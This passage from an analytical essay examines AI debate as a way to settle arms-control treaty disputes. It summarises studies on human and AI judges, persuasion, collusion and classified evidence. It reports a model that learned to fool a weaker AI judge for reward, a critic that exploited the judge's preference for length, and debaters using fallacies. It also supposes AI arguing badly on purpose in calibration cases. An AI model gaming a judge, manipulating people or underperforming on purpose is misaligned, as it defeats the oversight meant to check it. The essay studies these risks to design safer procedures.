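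An earlier version of the proof defined this stability condition wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the co-authors later found and corrected the error.

### Debates before human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without specialist knowledge. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject.

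Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In another group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate result is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gone from 41.3% to 50%. The final score was 53 right answers out of 92, which isn't far enough above half to rule out guessing.

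Combining judges' votes after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate made practically no difference. The members of a treaty panel should therefore probably vote separately, unlike delegations in commissions that have to reach agreement.

Debaters can also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used logical fallacies, jargon or extra length, or repeatedly returned to information the judge had seen first. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary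 rhetoric may have less effect. But a state preparing for a hearing could select its arguments in the same way.

Human advocates would be at a disadvantage against an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

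The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When an AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. These conversations had no opponent to correct false claims, so they can't show how often the truthful side would win a debate between two strong AI systems. But they support strict limits on how much each side may write.

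### Debates before weaker AI judges

An AI judge could hear far more cases than a panel, but the evidence for its reliability is mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Training makes the problem more serious. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind, rewarding it whenever a fixed, weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model eventually learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. But when the critic had no length limit, it won almost every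 debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

Under a treaty, each state would have its own copy of the judge and could train its AI against that copy in private. Nobody could make a state include a critic in this training. A state could also generate thousands of arguments and submit the one that worked best on its copy.

Debate may help a judge more when the debaters can change their minds. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two AI systems to look for the exact point of disagreement and to concede if the other had the better case. Weaker AI judges then chose the right answer to expert-level questions 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. However, the method assumes broadly honest participants, and the two systems sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Scientists from two countries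 might use it to find out why their models disagree, but a state that was hiding a violation would have no reason to concede.

Using several AI judges may be little more accurate than using one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. The gain was small because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

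Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. A stronger AI proposed answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it made no difference, judges checked much less once they had a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

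Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but two governments could test for both conditions before accepting an AI judge. They could also save time by starting with one objection and one reply.

### When both sides mislead the judge

The opponents in these experiments were AI systems set up by one research team, and rival governments might behave differently. Debate also normally assumes that at least one side is truthful. Suppose both states lie about the eight shipments, which actually total 31 kg. One claims 33 kg after falsifying its sixth running total, and the other claims 35 kg after falsifying its second and sixth. The questions lead the judge to the second shipment, where the state claiming 33 kg is right. If the judge simply declared that state the winner, it would approve a false total.

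Treating a win only as a refutation of the loser's claim is safer. The losing state can then use correct figures to challenge the total of 33, and the judge will find the false addition at the sixth shipment. Both claims fail, so the rules have to allow a verdict that neither side is right.

This procedure needs each government to be honest only about its rival's errors, which is usually in its interest. It is less reliable for arguments in words. Suppose a state has 702 launchers, claims 700, and is accused of having 760. A panel that must choose between the two figures may pick whichever is argued better.

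### Unequal AI systems

In the shipments example, a weaker AI is not much of a handicap, because either state can do the addition. But in an open-ended argument, a state with a much better AI could hide flaws from its opponent and win even when it is wrong.

The two governments could measure how strongly a win indicates that a state is right by having their systems argue both sides of invented cases with known answers. Suppose one state's AI wins 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the judge initially gives the state a 50% chance of being right, a win should raise that to only 69%. If a stronger opponent cut the 40% to 10% and left the 90% unchanged, a win should raise it to 90%. A government could distort the results by having its AI argue badly in the invented cases, so a poor record shouldn't entitle it to more trust later.

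The two states could also let each other use any commercial model, which would help a state that can't build its own. That state would then depend on the supplier, and might not want to give the supplier's system secret evidence.

### When the decisive fact is classified

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. A similar problem arises with a secret satellite picture. If an AI claims that the picture shows a banned missile, the judge should ignore the claim unless the AI's government releases the picture.

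Showing the picture only to the judge isn't enough, because the other state's AI can't attack evidence it hasn't seen. The judge would then hear from a single adviser whom nobody can contradict, which didn't improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Debate worked well in earlier experiments they summarise, where both debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but in a treaty dispute one debater often can't see the evidence.

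Sometimes the parties can reveal less. A state with a secret list of 1,000 launch sites could give the number of launchers in each half of the list. Its accuser says which number is too low, the state divides that half again, and after ten rounds they reach one site. The state then shows the judge that entry and keeps the rest of the list sealed. However, the accuser has to know roughly where the hidden launcher is, and its choices reveal that knowledge. The state also reveals the subtotals. Debate has no general way around the limit on proving claims about secret evidence without revealing it.

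If neither government will release the fact that would settle the dispute, the judge should answer "undecided", and the treaty's rule on burden of proof then determines what happens next. A judge that always had to name a winner would favour whichever government argued more convincingly without evidence.

### When both sides want the same false result

The judge acts only if the two parties disagree. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* makes clear that if they submit the same false total, the judge has no dispute to examine. Two governments might do this if each had exceeded a limit and wanted the treaty to survive, or if both wanted to reassure an ally. They might also both miss a violation by mistake, for example because their AI systems learned from the same pictures and overlook the same type of launcher.

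A third challenger would help with both problems. Canetti and colleagues' guarantee holds for more than two computers as long as at least one is honest, so a treaty could let other member states or an international agency dispute any result. But the challenger would need the underlying records, which the two parties might refuse to hand over.
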